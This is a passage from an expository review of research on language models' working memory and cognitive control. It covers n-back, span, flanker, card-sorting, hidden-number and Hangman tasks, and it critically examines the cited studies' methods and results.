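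For every *n* up to 9, the model gave the highest probability to the answers that fitted the instructed *n*. The probability fell off evenly on both sides, so in a 6-back test, the next most probable answers were those for 5-back and 7-back. Hu and Lewis see this as a sign that the model understood the task. Giving the model a worked example of every easier version, from 1-back upwards, helped. With them, judgement accuracy was 90% at 8-back and 9-back and 85% at 10-back.

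In this experiment, Llama 3.1 70B still named the right letter three times out of four at 8-back, so a capacity of 3 clearly doesn't apply to it. But its retrieval got worse as *n* increased, even while it was, by this measure, doing the right task. A misread instruction does not explain that part of the decline.

Hu and Lewis looked for a cause in the models' attention. For each attention head (one of the many units in a model that each compute their own pattern of attention), they measured how much attention each retrieved letter gave to the correct earlier letter. The best head in the strong Qwen 2 72B put 72% of its attention on the correct letter, compared with 39% in the weak Qwen 1.5 14B, and the larger model had a much bigger share of heads with high values. However, the best head in Llama 3.1 70B, the top performer, reached only 8.5%. The attention pattern therefore predicts success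 within the Qwen family but not across families, and Hu and Lewis say that the difference puzzles them.

### Does attention spread too thinly?

A different explanation is based on how attention is calculated. At each letter, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scores every earlier position and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to average the contents of those positions. If the weights are spread over many letters, the letter n steps back contributes less to the average.

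Gong and Zhang (2024), in *Self-Attention Limits Working Memory Capacity of Transformer-Based Models*, tested this idea with small transformers that they trained on n-back directly. Training removes the problem of understanding instructions, since the network learns the rule from 800 sequences with correct answers. Their main model had one layer and one attention head. They trained 50 copies for each *n* and measured the spread of attention by its entropy:

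*H* = −Σ *A*ᵢⱼ log *A*ᵢⱼ

Here *A*ᵢⱼ is the weight that letter *i* gives to letter *j*, and the sum runs over all pairs. A letter that puts all its weight on one earlier letter adds 0 to the total, while one that spreads its weight evenly over four adds log 4, or about 1.39.

During training, attention concentrated on the letter *n* places back, and accuracy rose with it. As *n* increased, attention became more spread out, as measured by its entropy, and accuracy fell. Gong and Zhang infer that this spreading may cause the capacity limit. The correlation does not establish this, and the results from their larger networks count against it. Most of the networks with a second layer or more heads scored above 95% on every version, with only slight declines. If these small additions nearly remove the limit, it is unclear why the limit would constrain a language model with dozens of layers.

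Gong, who worked on both 2024 papers, has since argued against the attention account. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (Gong, 2026) compares that account with an alternative in which the model finds the right letter but other letters interfere with its decision. Gong tested 15 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The models first saw three solved sequences, and the record of earlier answers was always correct, so they could not drift by copying their own mistakes.

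Median d-prime still fell, from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back and 0.52 at 6-back. Gong also checked which value of *n* best fitted each model's answers. The best-fitting value differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all involving small models at 4-back or above. The decline therefore holds up under a version of the check that had undermined the earlier result.

Most errors involved lures. At 2-back, the models answered "match" to a median of 79% of lures one place away from the target, compared with 4% of other non-targets. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also found more false alarms to lures than to control letters in 54 open-weight models, but those models made far more false alarms on ordinary non-targets than people do.

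To see where the process goes wrong, Gong examined the attention heads that contribute most to the task. When a model missed a true match, these heads were usually attending to the right letter. They attended elsewhere in a median of 16% of misses at 2-back and 7% at 3-back. Gong then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity, and it could tell matches from lures almost perfectly, even though the models' own answers barely separated them. The models had computed how far back the matching letter was but made little use of this information in their answers.

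Gong also tested two direct interventions on the models. Sharpening the attention of the three most important heads raised d-prime by a median of only 0.05, while weakening the identity information for every earlier letter except the target raised it by 0.60. In Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, the second intervention raised 3-back d-prime from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than the model's 2-back score without intervention.

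This is strong evidence against the idea that attention is too blurred, at least for these models. It is less conclusive about what happens instead, partly because the attention result does not hold for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model tested. Its heads were off target on 68% of misses at 2-back and 51% at 3-back, which the medians do not show. Gong acknowledges that individual heads matter less as models grow.

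A model may also misread the instruction by answering "match" whenever the current letter has appeared recently. Scoring its answers against other values of *n* would not reveal this, because it is not doing any version of n-back. The 2-back results nearly fit this pattern, since most of the models responded to between 80% and 94% of real targets, not much more often than to lures. Weakening the other letters would help such a model too, because it would hide the lures. Three solved examples should have ruled this out, but Hu and Lewis had already found that a worked example does not always convey the rule to a weak model.

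Xiong and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view some months before Gong, in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. According to Gong, they found that the models' errors are biased towards recent letters and that the internal representations of different letters overlap.

### The same grid as text and as an image

All of this work used text. In *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model behaves the same way when it receives the same information as an image. They used the spatial task, in which an X moves around a grid, to test Qwen2.5-7B, which reads only text, and its vision-language counterpart, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The sequences and instructions were the same in both formats. Each condition had 50 blocks of 24 trials, half of which were matches, and the grids ranged from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7.

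The text-only model did best. The vision-language model did slightly worse when it received the grids as text and much worse when it received them as images. At 1-back, accuracy and d-prime were high in both text conditions, but the model missed many matches with images. At 2-back and 3-back, d-prime with images stayed close to zero on every grid size. The ordering was the same in a larger, 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 pair and in a pair of Llama models, although the gap was smaller for Llama.

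Qwen2.5-VL-7B did worse at n-back with image grids than with text grids, but trouble locating the X in images does not explain the difference. When Liang and colleagues showed the model a single grid and asked where the X was, it was right on 77% to 82% of images, depending on grid size, but on only 53.5% to 70% of text grids.

They then ran their own version of the misreading check, using the difference between the log-probabilities the model gave to "match" and "no match" rather than its final answers. This difference reveals a leaning even when the model always gives the same answer. It fitted 1-back best whether the instructions asked for 1-back, 2-back or 3-back.

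The near-zero scores at 2-back and 3-back are therefore poor evidence about visual working memory, because the models were mostly comparing the wrong pair of grids. Liang and colleagues deliberately kept the prompts simple, without the worked examples that had led Gemma 2 27B to do the right task. The 1-back comparison is fairer because the model tended to follow the instructed task there, and its scores were still much lower with images than with text. This suggests that using images hurts performance even when the model has to look back only one step.

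Grid size also affected the model's behavior. Two random positions are the same one time in 9 on a 3 × 3 grid but only one time in 49 on a 7 × 7 grid, so small grids produce many more accidental repeats. Liang and colleagues found that at 1-back, these repeats made it harder for the model to tell non-matches from matches on all but the smallest grid. On the 3 × 3 grid, the model answered "no match" on essentially every trial in more than half of the blocks.

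This supports Gong and colleagues' suspicion about why larger grids had helped ChatGPT. The advantage of larger grids remained with images, which used the same number of tokens at every grid size, so it doesn't depend on larger text grids taking up more tokens. Changing the grid therefore also changes the amount of interference, even if *n* stays the same.

### What still supports a capacity limit

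Newer models do much better on the standard task. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1-back, 2-back and 3-back tasks, and recruited 50 people for a set of memory tasks that included the same three. The people averaged 86.6% correct across the three, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 93.1%. Two Qwen3 models that reason before answering, with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, scored 100%. Qwen3-8B scored 99.6% even with its reasoning mode off, so a long chain of thought is not always necessary up to 3-back.

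Two models did badly. Llama 3.3 70B scored 31.5%, and the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-30B scored zero. Guessing between "same" and "different" would do better than that, so zero cannot be a measure of memory. In another condition of the same experiment, Wang and colleagues made the models answer only from a notebook with four short entries. Both models improved despite having less information, with Qwen3-30B scoring 84.8% and Llama 3.3 70B scoring 87.4%. Wang and colleagues don't say what went wrong in the ordinary version, but a misunderstood instruction or answer format is far more likely than a memory limit.

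The original case for a human-like limit in ChatGPT is therefore weak. GPT-3.5's scores match those of a model that drifted into the wrong task, and its supposed capacity of 3 depended on a chosen cutoff. Llama 3.1 70B, tested up to 10-back, and most of Gong's 15 models provide better evidence for a limit, because their performance declined even though they passed some check of their understanding. Even for these models, "capacity" is misleading if it suggests a store that fills up. Interference fits the evidence better, because the errors cluster on lures and the relevant information is still present inside the model.

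Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found the same kind of difficulty outside n-back. They gave models a series of values, each replacing the one before, and asked for the latest. Accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference, with no sign of levelling off, in models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters. They treat resistance to this interference as a measure of working memory capacity. That is reasonable, but it measures how well a model selects the right item more than how many items it can hold.

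A limit also appears when a model has to update a value many times without writing anything down. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short stories in which characters gain and lose points. In one, Leo starts with 15, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, so he ends with 12. The models had to reply with only the final number, within 16 tokens. They correctly answered 84.9% of single-step sums, 31.7% of problems with three to seven updates, and 0.8% of problems with 100 updates.

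When Hou and colleagues allowed 512 tokens and asked for written steps, accuracy on the same problems with three to seven updates rose from 31.7% to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models got all of them right. The token limit, rather than difficulty tracking points, caused part of the original failure. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 in the short format because it started explaining and ran out of tokens every time. With the same prompt and a higher token limit, it scored 60. Hou and colleagues therefore warn against treating a low score as a fixed capacity.

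GPT-5.2 is more informative because it never ran out of tokens on the shorter problems. With its reasoning turned off, it solved 56 of the 60 problems with three to seven updates, but only 21 of the 140 with 10 to 100 updates. All the updates were in its context window, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation. The model seems to be limited by how much it can work out before it starts to write. Hou and colleagues did not test written steps on the longer sequences, so their results don't show how far writing would raise that limit.

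## Memory spans compared with attention and flexibility in open models

The n-back task is only one measure of working memory, and a low score on it may mean that the model did the wrong version of the task. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis and colleagues added digit spans, operation span and reading span as measures of working memory, a flanker task for inhibition, and card sorting for flexibility. They conclude that language models hold more in memory than people do but are worse at ignoring distractions and adapting to new rules.

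### Long spans, except in reverse

The main comparison covers six instruction-tuned open models from 2024: Gemma 2 with 9 and 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Qwen2 with 7 and 72 billion. The researchers added reasoning models for some tests and two vision-language models for card sorting. They compressed the larger models to 4-bit form to fit their hardware, which may have reduced those models' accuracy.

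Rewording a prompt can change a model's score considerably, so the study used thirty versions of the instructions, with different phrasing and layout, and averaged the results. It did not test people, so its human figures are rough estimates from earlier publications.

In this version of the operation span task, the model has to remember numbers instead of words. The reading span task replaces the sums with sentences. The model judges whether each sentence makes sense, and after two to six rounds it recalls the words that followed the sentences.

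| Share correct | 50 digits forward | 15 digits backward | Operation span | Reading span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2 72B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| People (estimate) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

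The forward-span scores mostly show that these models can copy. So do the scores on operation and reading span, where the model has to find the right items among the sums or sentences and repeat them.

Backward span is more informative. The digits are equally available in both tasks, so the drop from near-perfect recall of 50 digits forward to scores between 0.00 and 0.83 on 15 digits backward must come from the reversal. This is plausibly because a model copying forward can find the digit it has just written and continue with whatever came next, which is a common pattern in ordinary text. Reversed lists are rare, and any list of 15 digits contains repeats, so the model can easily lose its place. Hardly anyone could reverse 15 digits after hearing them once, though, so the models are weak at reversal only compared with their own forward spans.

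### Finding the middle letter

The flanker task used strings of 5 to 11 letters. The model had to give one reply if the middle letter was X or C and another if it was V or B. "XXCXX" is congruent, because X and C require the same reply, while "BBCBB" is incongruent. People take 300 to 500 milliseconds to respond. De Langis and colleagues had no reaction times for the models, so they recorded accuracy and the probability that the model assigned to the correct reply.

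The models got about 40% to 60% of incongruent strings right, compared with 93% to 96% for people. Even when a model answered correctly, its answer had a lower probability if the flankers conflicted with it.

This could be a failure of inhibition, but the models may also have had trouble finding the middle letter. A person sees it at a glance, whereas a model has to work out its position in a sequence of tokens. Congruent trials do not test this, because every letter leads to the same reply, so a model that always answered from the first letter would get them all right. Asking the models to name the middle letter would have helped to separate the two explanations.

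Chain of thought greatly reduced the problem. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on incongruent strings rose from 0.471 to 0.910 when the researchers used a version trained to reason on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and its congruency effect shrank from 47 percentage points to 7. The accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.638 to 0.985. The reasoning often ran to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it was as long for congruent strings as for incongruent ones. In one example, the reasoning raised the possibility that "the middle letter" meant the third letter rather than the exact centre. This is a problem of location, which a model can solve by numbering the letters in its written reasoning, so the improvement doesn't show that the models became better at inhibition.

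### Card sorting close to guessing

For card sorting, the researchers described each card in words, such as "two red triangles", and offered four options. Each rule (colour, shape or number) applied for 10 to 15 cards in a row and came up twice. No option matched the card in two ways, so the model's choice usually showed which feature it had used.

The models received three kinds of prompt. The first followed the instructions for human participants, which are deliberately vague. The second added the strategy of keeping the same rule after "correct" and trying a different one after "incorrect". The third also arranged the information under headings.

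| | Human-style prompt | With strategy | With strategy and headings | Perseverative errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.12 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.05–0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.00–0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.04–0.09 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.07–0.08 |
| Qwen2 72B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.06–0.09 |
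| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.07–0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.08–0.09 |
| Healthy adults | 0.77 | – | – | 0.12 |

A player who picked one of the three features at random for every card would score about 0.33. With the human-style prompt, five of the six text models scored 0.30 to 0.32, so they showed little sign of learning from the feedback. Gemma 2 9B scored below a random choice among the four options, which suggests that it also had trouble with the answer format. Showing the cards as images gave no clear advantage.

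The scores with the strategy are more surprising, because the best was only 0.52. A player who followthe strategy exactly, and remembered nothing before the previous card, would make about two errors after each rule change: one on discovering the change and, on average, one more while trying the other rules. Over 10 to 15 cards, that gives a score of at least 0.80. This suggests that storage was not the main obstacle, because the task needs very little of it.

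Another card-sorting prompt, which the paper's appendix calls the original template, contains a mistake. Its example for the number rule shows two yellow triangles and marks "four green triangles" as the correct match, but that option matches by shape. The correct option was "two blue crosses". The appendix uses this template to show how the researchers reworded their prompts, and both reworded versions repeat the mistake. This would have taught the models a wrong meaning for one of the three rules, but it is unclear which scores, if any, came from these versions.

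Reasoning improved card sorting little or not at all. The reasoning version of Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.14 and 0.30, no better overall than the ordinary version. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model from 2025, reached 0.53 with the strategy prompt, but de Langis and colleagues compared it with the older Qwen2 7B, so the difference may come from the newer model rather than the reasoning. Some chains of thought had not finished after 30,000 tokens, and in some, the model invented cards or abandoned a rule just after being told it was correct. Other models have sorted cards much better in other studies.

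The researchers also report that, unlike in people, larger memory spans did not go with better control in the models. Six models are too few to establish this, and the three larger models beat all three smaller ones both at recalling 15 digits backward and in their best card-sorting scores. In the conference's online abstract, de Langis and colleagues write, fairly cautiously, that models "may have deficits in attentional control and cognitive flexibility".

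### Two versions of the error count

An earlier version of the paper, posted in 2025, put perseverative errors in card sorting at 0.31 to 0.50, which would suggest that models get stuck on old rules, as Milner's patients did. The published version puts them at 0.00 to 0.10, and nearly all the errors are of other kinds. The two results need different explanations, because a model can only get stuck on a rule it has already learned.

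The published paper does not mention the earlier figures or explain the change. It states that its cards are unambiguous, and its prompts are new. Ambiguous cards could have inflated the first count if a choice based on another feature also matched the old rule. The original template in the appendix contains such a card: for "two red circles", the option "one red circle" matches in both colour and shape. A change of cards is therefore a reasonable but unconfirmed explanation.

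The scoring may have changed too. De Langis and colleagues attribute the low count to the models' failure to learn any rule, but random answers would often match the previous rule by chance. Picking features at random would produce such errors on about 28% of cards, and picking among the four options at random would do so on about 21%. The published figures are well below both. Either the models somehow avoided the previous rule, or the researchers counted only some of the responses that fitted it. Without the researchers' counting rule, neither set of figures is good evidence about perseveration in these models.

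Part of the appendix may also predate the new experiment. In that part, accuracy fell as the conversation went on, with correlations between −0.28 and −0.51 for the six text models, the same numbers as in the earlier version.

### When old values get in the way

De Langis and colleagues suggest that difficulty with updating may connect the weaker results. Both n-back and card sorting require a model to act on recent information and disregard what came before. Card sorting is a poor test of this explanation, because a model can also fail by never working out the rule.

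The task in *Unable to Forget* is to report the latest value in a series, which requires no inference. The main experiment mixed together the values for 46 categories, so "visual art: Pollock" might be followed some lines later by "visual art: Basquiat". Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information, such as the earlier values here, disrupts the recall of newer information.

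With three values per category, the medium-sized and large models made no mistakes. With 400, the large models still did fairly well, but all but one of the medium-sized models got every answer wrong. When the lists were shorter, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the correct one. As the lists grew, models returned values from much further back, and on the longest lists they increasingly named words that had never appeared.

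The early errors fit the updating explanation well. The model chose a value that a later entry had replaced, even though the correct one was in the context window. Old values are not updated in the window but remain there, so a model has to pick out the latest one every time, whereas a person can forget outdated values. Telling the models to forget earlier values helped very little. The models also seem unlikely to have misunderstood the task, because accuracy still declined when they first had to describe its goal.

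Other results fit a limit on how much a model can handle at once. In one version of the task, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length, with 46 categories and either 125 or 350 values for each, and varied only how many categories the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories but scored below 5% with all 46, so text length alone does not cause the decline. The number of outdated values per category also stayed the same, while the number of answers the model had to find grew. This looks more like a load on capacity than a difficulty with updating. Longer values had a similar effect. Every model fell below 40% when each value consisted of ten words joined together instead of one.

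Wang and Sun explain all of this with a single limited resource for resisting interference. Larger models had more of it, but the size of a model's context window made no significant difference. This explanation may be right, but long values are also harder to copy exactly, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

These results support a narrower version of the claim by de Langis and colleagues, namely that models can have the right information in their context and still choose outdated information instead. This probably does not explain near-random card sorting, because the strategy requires only the last card and its feedback, and the larger models in *Unable to Forget* handled small numbers of replacements without error.

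### A number that is nowhere in the text

All of these tests leave the material in the context window, so they cannot show whether a model can hold anything that is not in the context. In *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, first posted as *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked 17 models to think of a number and not say it. The conversation then contains the request, a reply confirming that the model has chosen, and the later questions, but never the number, so attention cannot retrieve it from an earlier token.

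Nobody can inspect the hidden number directly, so the researchers relied on a rule of probability. They told a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and, in separate runs, asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on, with 200 runs for each number. If the model always has exactly one number in mind and answers truthfully, then

*P*(yes to 1) + *P*(yes to 2) + … + *P*(yes to 10) = 1

For 11 of the 17 models, the total was below 0.05. These models answered "no" to almost everything, even when the numbers they were asked about together covered every possibility. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to 1, with a total of 1.085, but this seems to be a coincidence, because its total was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20.

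Even a total of exactly 1 would not prove that a model remembers a choice. A model that always says "yes" to 7 and "no" to everything else passes the test without storing anything, because it can arrive at 7 afresh each time. GPT-4o said "yes" to 7 in about 60% of runs, and in about 90% when the researchers made its sampling less random.

In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to think of an object and answer up to 250 questions about it, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in all 200 games, after 41 questions on average. GPT-4o completed 13.5% of its games without a contradiction.

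The researchers attribute this mainly to the missing hidden object, but their control weakens the argument. When they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings for size, weight and the other properties, GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so memory could not have been the problem. Even a low error rate is enough to fail most games of this length, since a model that made one fatal mistake in every 200 answers would complete only about 29% of them.

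The third test adapts a magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, repeat them to make eight, and then move and remove numbers as instructed. After the first few moves, the first and last numbers in the list are always the same. The model sets the first aside, and the remaining steps eliminate everything except the last, so the two numbers it reports at the end should match. Without written reasoning, models produced a matching pair in at most 26% of 150 attempts. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, succeeded every time, and o3-mini succeeded in 97% of attempts. But the researchers had written the model's earlier replies in advance ("Okay! I've got 4 numbers"), so the model had no opportunity to choose numbers in private. A reasoning model could make up four numbers at the end and work through the steps in writing, so its success shows that it can manipulate numbers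 but not that it can hold one in memory from one turn to the next.

### Why an ordinary chat has nowhere to keep a secret

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that the failure follows from how chat systems work. Suppose a model hosting Hangman sees only the public conversation, and both "cat" and "car" still fit everything it has said. If the player guesses T, the model should say yes if it chose "cat" and no if it chose "car". But the conversation is the same in both cases, so the probability that the model says yes is also the same. Without a record of its choice, the model cannot reliably stick to it.

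They present this as a proof that no such system can both keep a secret open and answer consistently. The proof assumes that the same conversation could have occurred with either secret word. A public conversation cannot preserve a free choice among several secrets, but a model that always picked "cat" after a particular opening could work out the word again at every turn and remain consistent, much like a model that always settles on 7.

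Baldelli and colleagues test whether a model has a fixed secret by copying a game into several branches partway through. They ask for the secret word in one branch and ask about other words that fit in the rest. A consistent model confirms only the word it revealed. Standard chat models failed regardless of size, and the researchers also documented failures in the consumer versions of ChatGPT with GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Keeping the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, or giving it private notes, restored consistency in Hangman. But *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) reports consistency of only 16% to 20% for one model with private notes in a harder game, where the model plays a patient with a secret illness.

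These games complicate the contrast between strong storage and weak updating. Storage looks strong in span tasks because the items remain in the context window. Once the information is no longer there, an ordinary chat model fails to maintain it, before any updating is required. People can silently remember a number, so comparing chat models with them is informative, but the comparison applies to the whole system, including what the developer deletes between turns.

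The problem was still present in a consumer product in late 2026. On 26 November, Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with ChatGPT Voice in which it was supposed to choose a five-digit number and score their guesses. It said each time that it had chosen a number, but it contradicted itself in every game, with the first contradiction coming between the fourth and seventh guesses. In one game, its first six answers left 73685 as the only possibility, but when the researchers guessed that number, ChatGPT said that only two digits were right. A host with a real number could also make mistakes when comparing digits, but in four games the number ChatGPT eventually named conflicted with most of its earlier answers. In the fifth, it said it had forgotten its number.

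Some newer interfaces do give a model somewhere to keep its secret number. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI lets developers carry earlier reasoning into later turns, and newer Claude models keep it by default. If the model writes the number in that reasoning, it can consult it later without the user seeing it. The same model could therefore pass a hidden-number test through one interface and fail it through another.

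## Changing the sorting rule and changing the task

Set shifting and task switching are both forms of flexibility, but only set shifting requires finding a new rule from feedback. A model that switches well between known tasks may still be poor at finding a rule. De Langis and colleagues found near-random card-sorting scores in open models, but these scores concern only set shifting.

### Card sorting with and without written reasoning

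*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all released in mid-2024, on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. Each run had 64 cards, and the sorting rule changed after ten correct answers in a row. The models either saw the cards as images or read descriptions of them, and either answered at once or reasoned in writing first. Each model did ten runs in each of the four combinations. Thirty healthy adults aged 20 to 35 did the image version on a website.

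The main score was the number of categories completed, each a run of ten correct answers. In practice the maximum is five, because each rule change normally causes at least one error and completing six categories would therefore take at least 65 cards.

| Categories completed | Images, immediate answer | Text, immediate answer | Images, with reasoning | Text, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
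| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.1 | 0.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 5.0 |

The people averaged 4.7. Hao and colleagues conclude that the models can match or surpass human set shifting. The results support "match", at least for models that reason in writing, but "surpass" is harder to defend. The people were already close to the maximum, and Claude got its perfect score using text descriptions that the people did not get. When Claude was given images, as the people were, it scored 4.8.

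Gemini and GPT-4o did much worse with images than with text, even when they reasoned. Both recognised every colour and shape, but they sometimes miscounted the symbols on a card. Hao and colleagues think an occasional misreading was enough to make a model drop a correct rule. This is plausible because a model that misreads a card also misinterprets the feedback on it.

The models had probably read about this test in training, so the researchers wrote a version about alien planets, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results were similar, so the models probably did not depend on the familiar wording. They could still have recognised the test's structure, in which a hidden rule changes after a run of successes.

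The instructions also helped by stating that the rule would never combine features. When the researchers removed that sentence, Gemini fell from 4.8 categories to 2.6, GPT-4o from 4.6 to 3.5, and Claude from 5.0 to 4.7.

### Which errors are perseverative

Suppose a player has been sorting correctly by colour and the rule changes to shape at the fourth card below. Each option matches the card on only one feature, so every choice shows which rule the player followed.

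| Card | Correct rule | Player sorts by | Feedback | Type of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Colour | Colour | Right | |
| 2 | Colour | Colour | Right | |
| 3 | Colour | Colour | Right | |
| 4 | Shape | Colour | Wrong | Unavoidable |
| 5 | Shape | Colour | Wrong | Perseverative |
| 6 | Shape | Number | Wrong | Exploratory |
| 7 | Shape | Colour | Wrong | Perseverative |
| 8 | Shape | Shape | Right | |
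| 9 | Shape | Shape | Right | |
| 10 | Shape | Shape | Right | |

The player makes four errors, and two of them are perseverative. The error on card 4 is not perseverative, because the player could not have known that the rule had changed. The error on card 6 is not perseverative either, because the player is trying a new rule, which is a sensible response to the feedback.

Hao and colleagues counted any error that follows the previous rule as perseverative, so this player would have three. By that count, Claude averaged 6.3 perseverative errors per run with text and reasoning, and the people averaged 6.9. Roughly five of these were the unavoidable errors after rule changes, which leaves one or two real perseverative errors per run for both.

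The models got stuck far more often when they had to answer immediately. With text, Claude completed one category in five of its ten runs and none in the other five. Perseverative errors require a previous rule, so Claude's average of 15.9 per run must come entirely from the five runs in which it completed a category. That is about 32 errors in each, on the roughly 48 cards left after the first category. The same calculation gives about 39 errors on 52 cards for GPT-4o and 25 on 45 for Gemini. A player who picked features at random would follow the old rule on about a third of cards. These figures cover only 12 runs, but they suggest that models that learned a first rule without written reasoning usually kept using it after it stopped working.

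### Acting like a patient

Hao and colleagues also told the models to play someone with one of three problems linked to the prefrontal cortex: trouble keeping a goal in mind, trouble with inhibition, or trouble updating behaviour when circumstances change. All of these runs used text and written reasoning.

| Categories completed | No role | Poor goal maintenance | Poor inhibition | Poor updating |
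|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

Hao and colleagues compare these results with those of patients with frontal damage and suggest that the models "may possess a cognitive architecture" similar to the brain's, at least for set shifting. That conclusion doesn't follow from the results, because a model could produce these scores without such an architecture by making the kinds of mistakes it had been told to make. The prompt described the deficit, and the training data very probably included accounts of how such patients behave. The researchers acknowledge that the role-play may reflect stereotypes of patients rather than the mechanisms of their disorders.

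The models' results also match those of patients only loosely. Hao and colleagues report that the inhibition role impaired performance most in every model, but GPT-4o completed more categories in that role than in the goal-maintenance role. The updating role describes someone who has difficulty changing rules, so it should produce the most perseverative errors, but in GPT-4o and Claude it produced the fewest of the three roles.

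Studies of real brain damage usually include a control task in which the rule stays the same. *Dissociating Frontal Lobe Lesion Induced Deficits in Rule Value Learning* (2025) describes 18 monkeys that learned a similar matching task before surgeons removed part of their frontal cortex. Whichever part they lost, the monkeys could still match by colour or shape when the rule was fixed, so their later difficulties could not come from poor vision or an inability to match. Hao and colleagues did not include this control in their role-play. In the inhibition role, Gemini needed 32 cards on average to complete its first category, up from 13, so it was doing badly before any rule changed.

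Role-play would be more informative if it predicted a symptom that nobody had yet described and doctors then found it in patients. Another approach is to damage the model itself. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), Ev Fedorenko, who studies the brain's language system, proposes finding the circuits that a language model needs for some ability, disabling them, and comparing the result with patients who have aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. Any resemblance to patients would be harder to explain as imitation, because the experimenter would have changed how the model works.

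### Separating attention from learned answers

Card sorting does not show why someone keeps sorting by colour after the rule changes. The person may still be attending to colour in general, or may just have learned that red cards go with the red reference card. The reference cards stay the same throughout, so both habits lead to the same errors.

The intradimensional/extradimensional test separates them by introducing new stimuli at each shift. Suppose a person has learned to choose a particular shape and ignore the lines drawn over it. When the experimenter replaces all the shapes and lines, only the tendency to attend to shape can carry over. This tendency helps in an intradimensional shift, where shape still matters, and gets in the way in an extradimensional shift, where lines now matter. Both shifts require learning new patterns, so the extra errors on the extradimensional shift are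 a fairly clean measure of attentional set.

*A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* (Talwar, Cormack and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard computer version. It has nine stages, and a person passes each by making six correct choices in a row within 50 trials. The same dimension, such as shape, stays relevant for the first seven stages, which gives people time to form a strong attentional set before the extradimensional shift at stage 8. The test also includes reversals, which separately measure the ability to drop a learned answer. Card sorting has no intradimensional shift to compare with the extradimensional one.

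Talwar and colleagues fitted mathematical models to the choices of two groups of more than 700 volunteers. In the models with attention, the value of a pattern is

*V* = *a*(shape) × *w*(shape) + *a*(lines) × *w*(lines)

Here *w* is the value the person has learned for a particular shape or set of lines, and *a* is the attention they pay to that dimension. The two attention weights add up to 1. New patterns start with *w* at zero, but *a* carries over. Suppose *a* is 0.9 for shape and 0.1 for lines, and lines have just become relevant. If the person has learned a value of 0.5 for the correct lines and only 0.1 for a misleading shape, the lines contribute 0.05 and the shape 0.09, so they will tend to choose the wrong pattern.

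Hardly anyone has used this test on AI systems. The closest study, *Modeling Attention during Dimensional Shifts with Counterfactual and Delayed Feedback* (Malloy, Seow and Gonzalez, 2025), tested simple simulated learners on both kinds of shift. After 50 choices, the relevant feature value changed, either within the same dimension or to another one. With immediate feedback, only one of the four types of learner showed the human pattern of doing worse just after an extradimensional shift than just after an intradimensional one. That learner used stored experiences to calculate how much each dimension had revealed about the reward. A learner that adjusted its attention after each reward did not show the pattern, although the researchers had expected it to.

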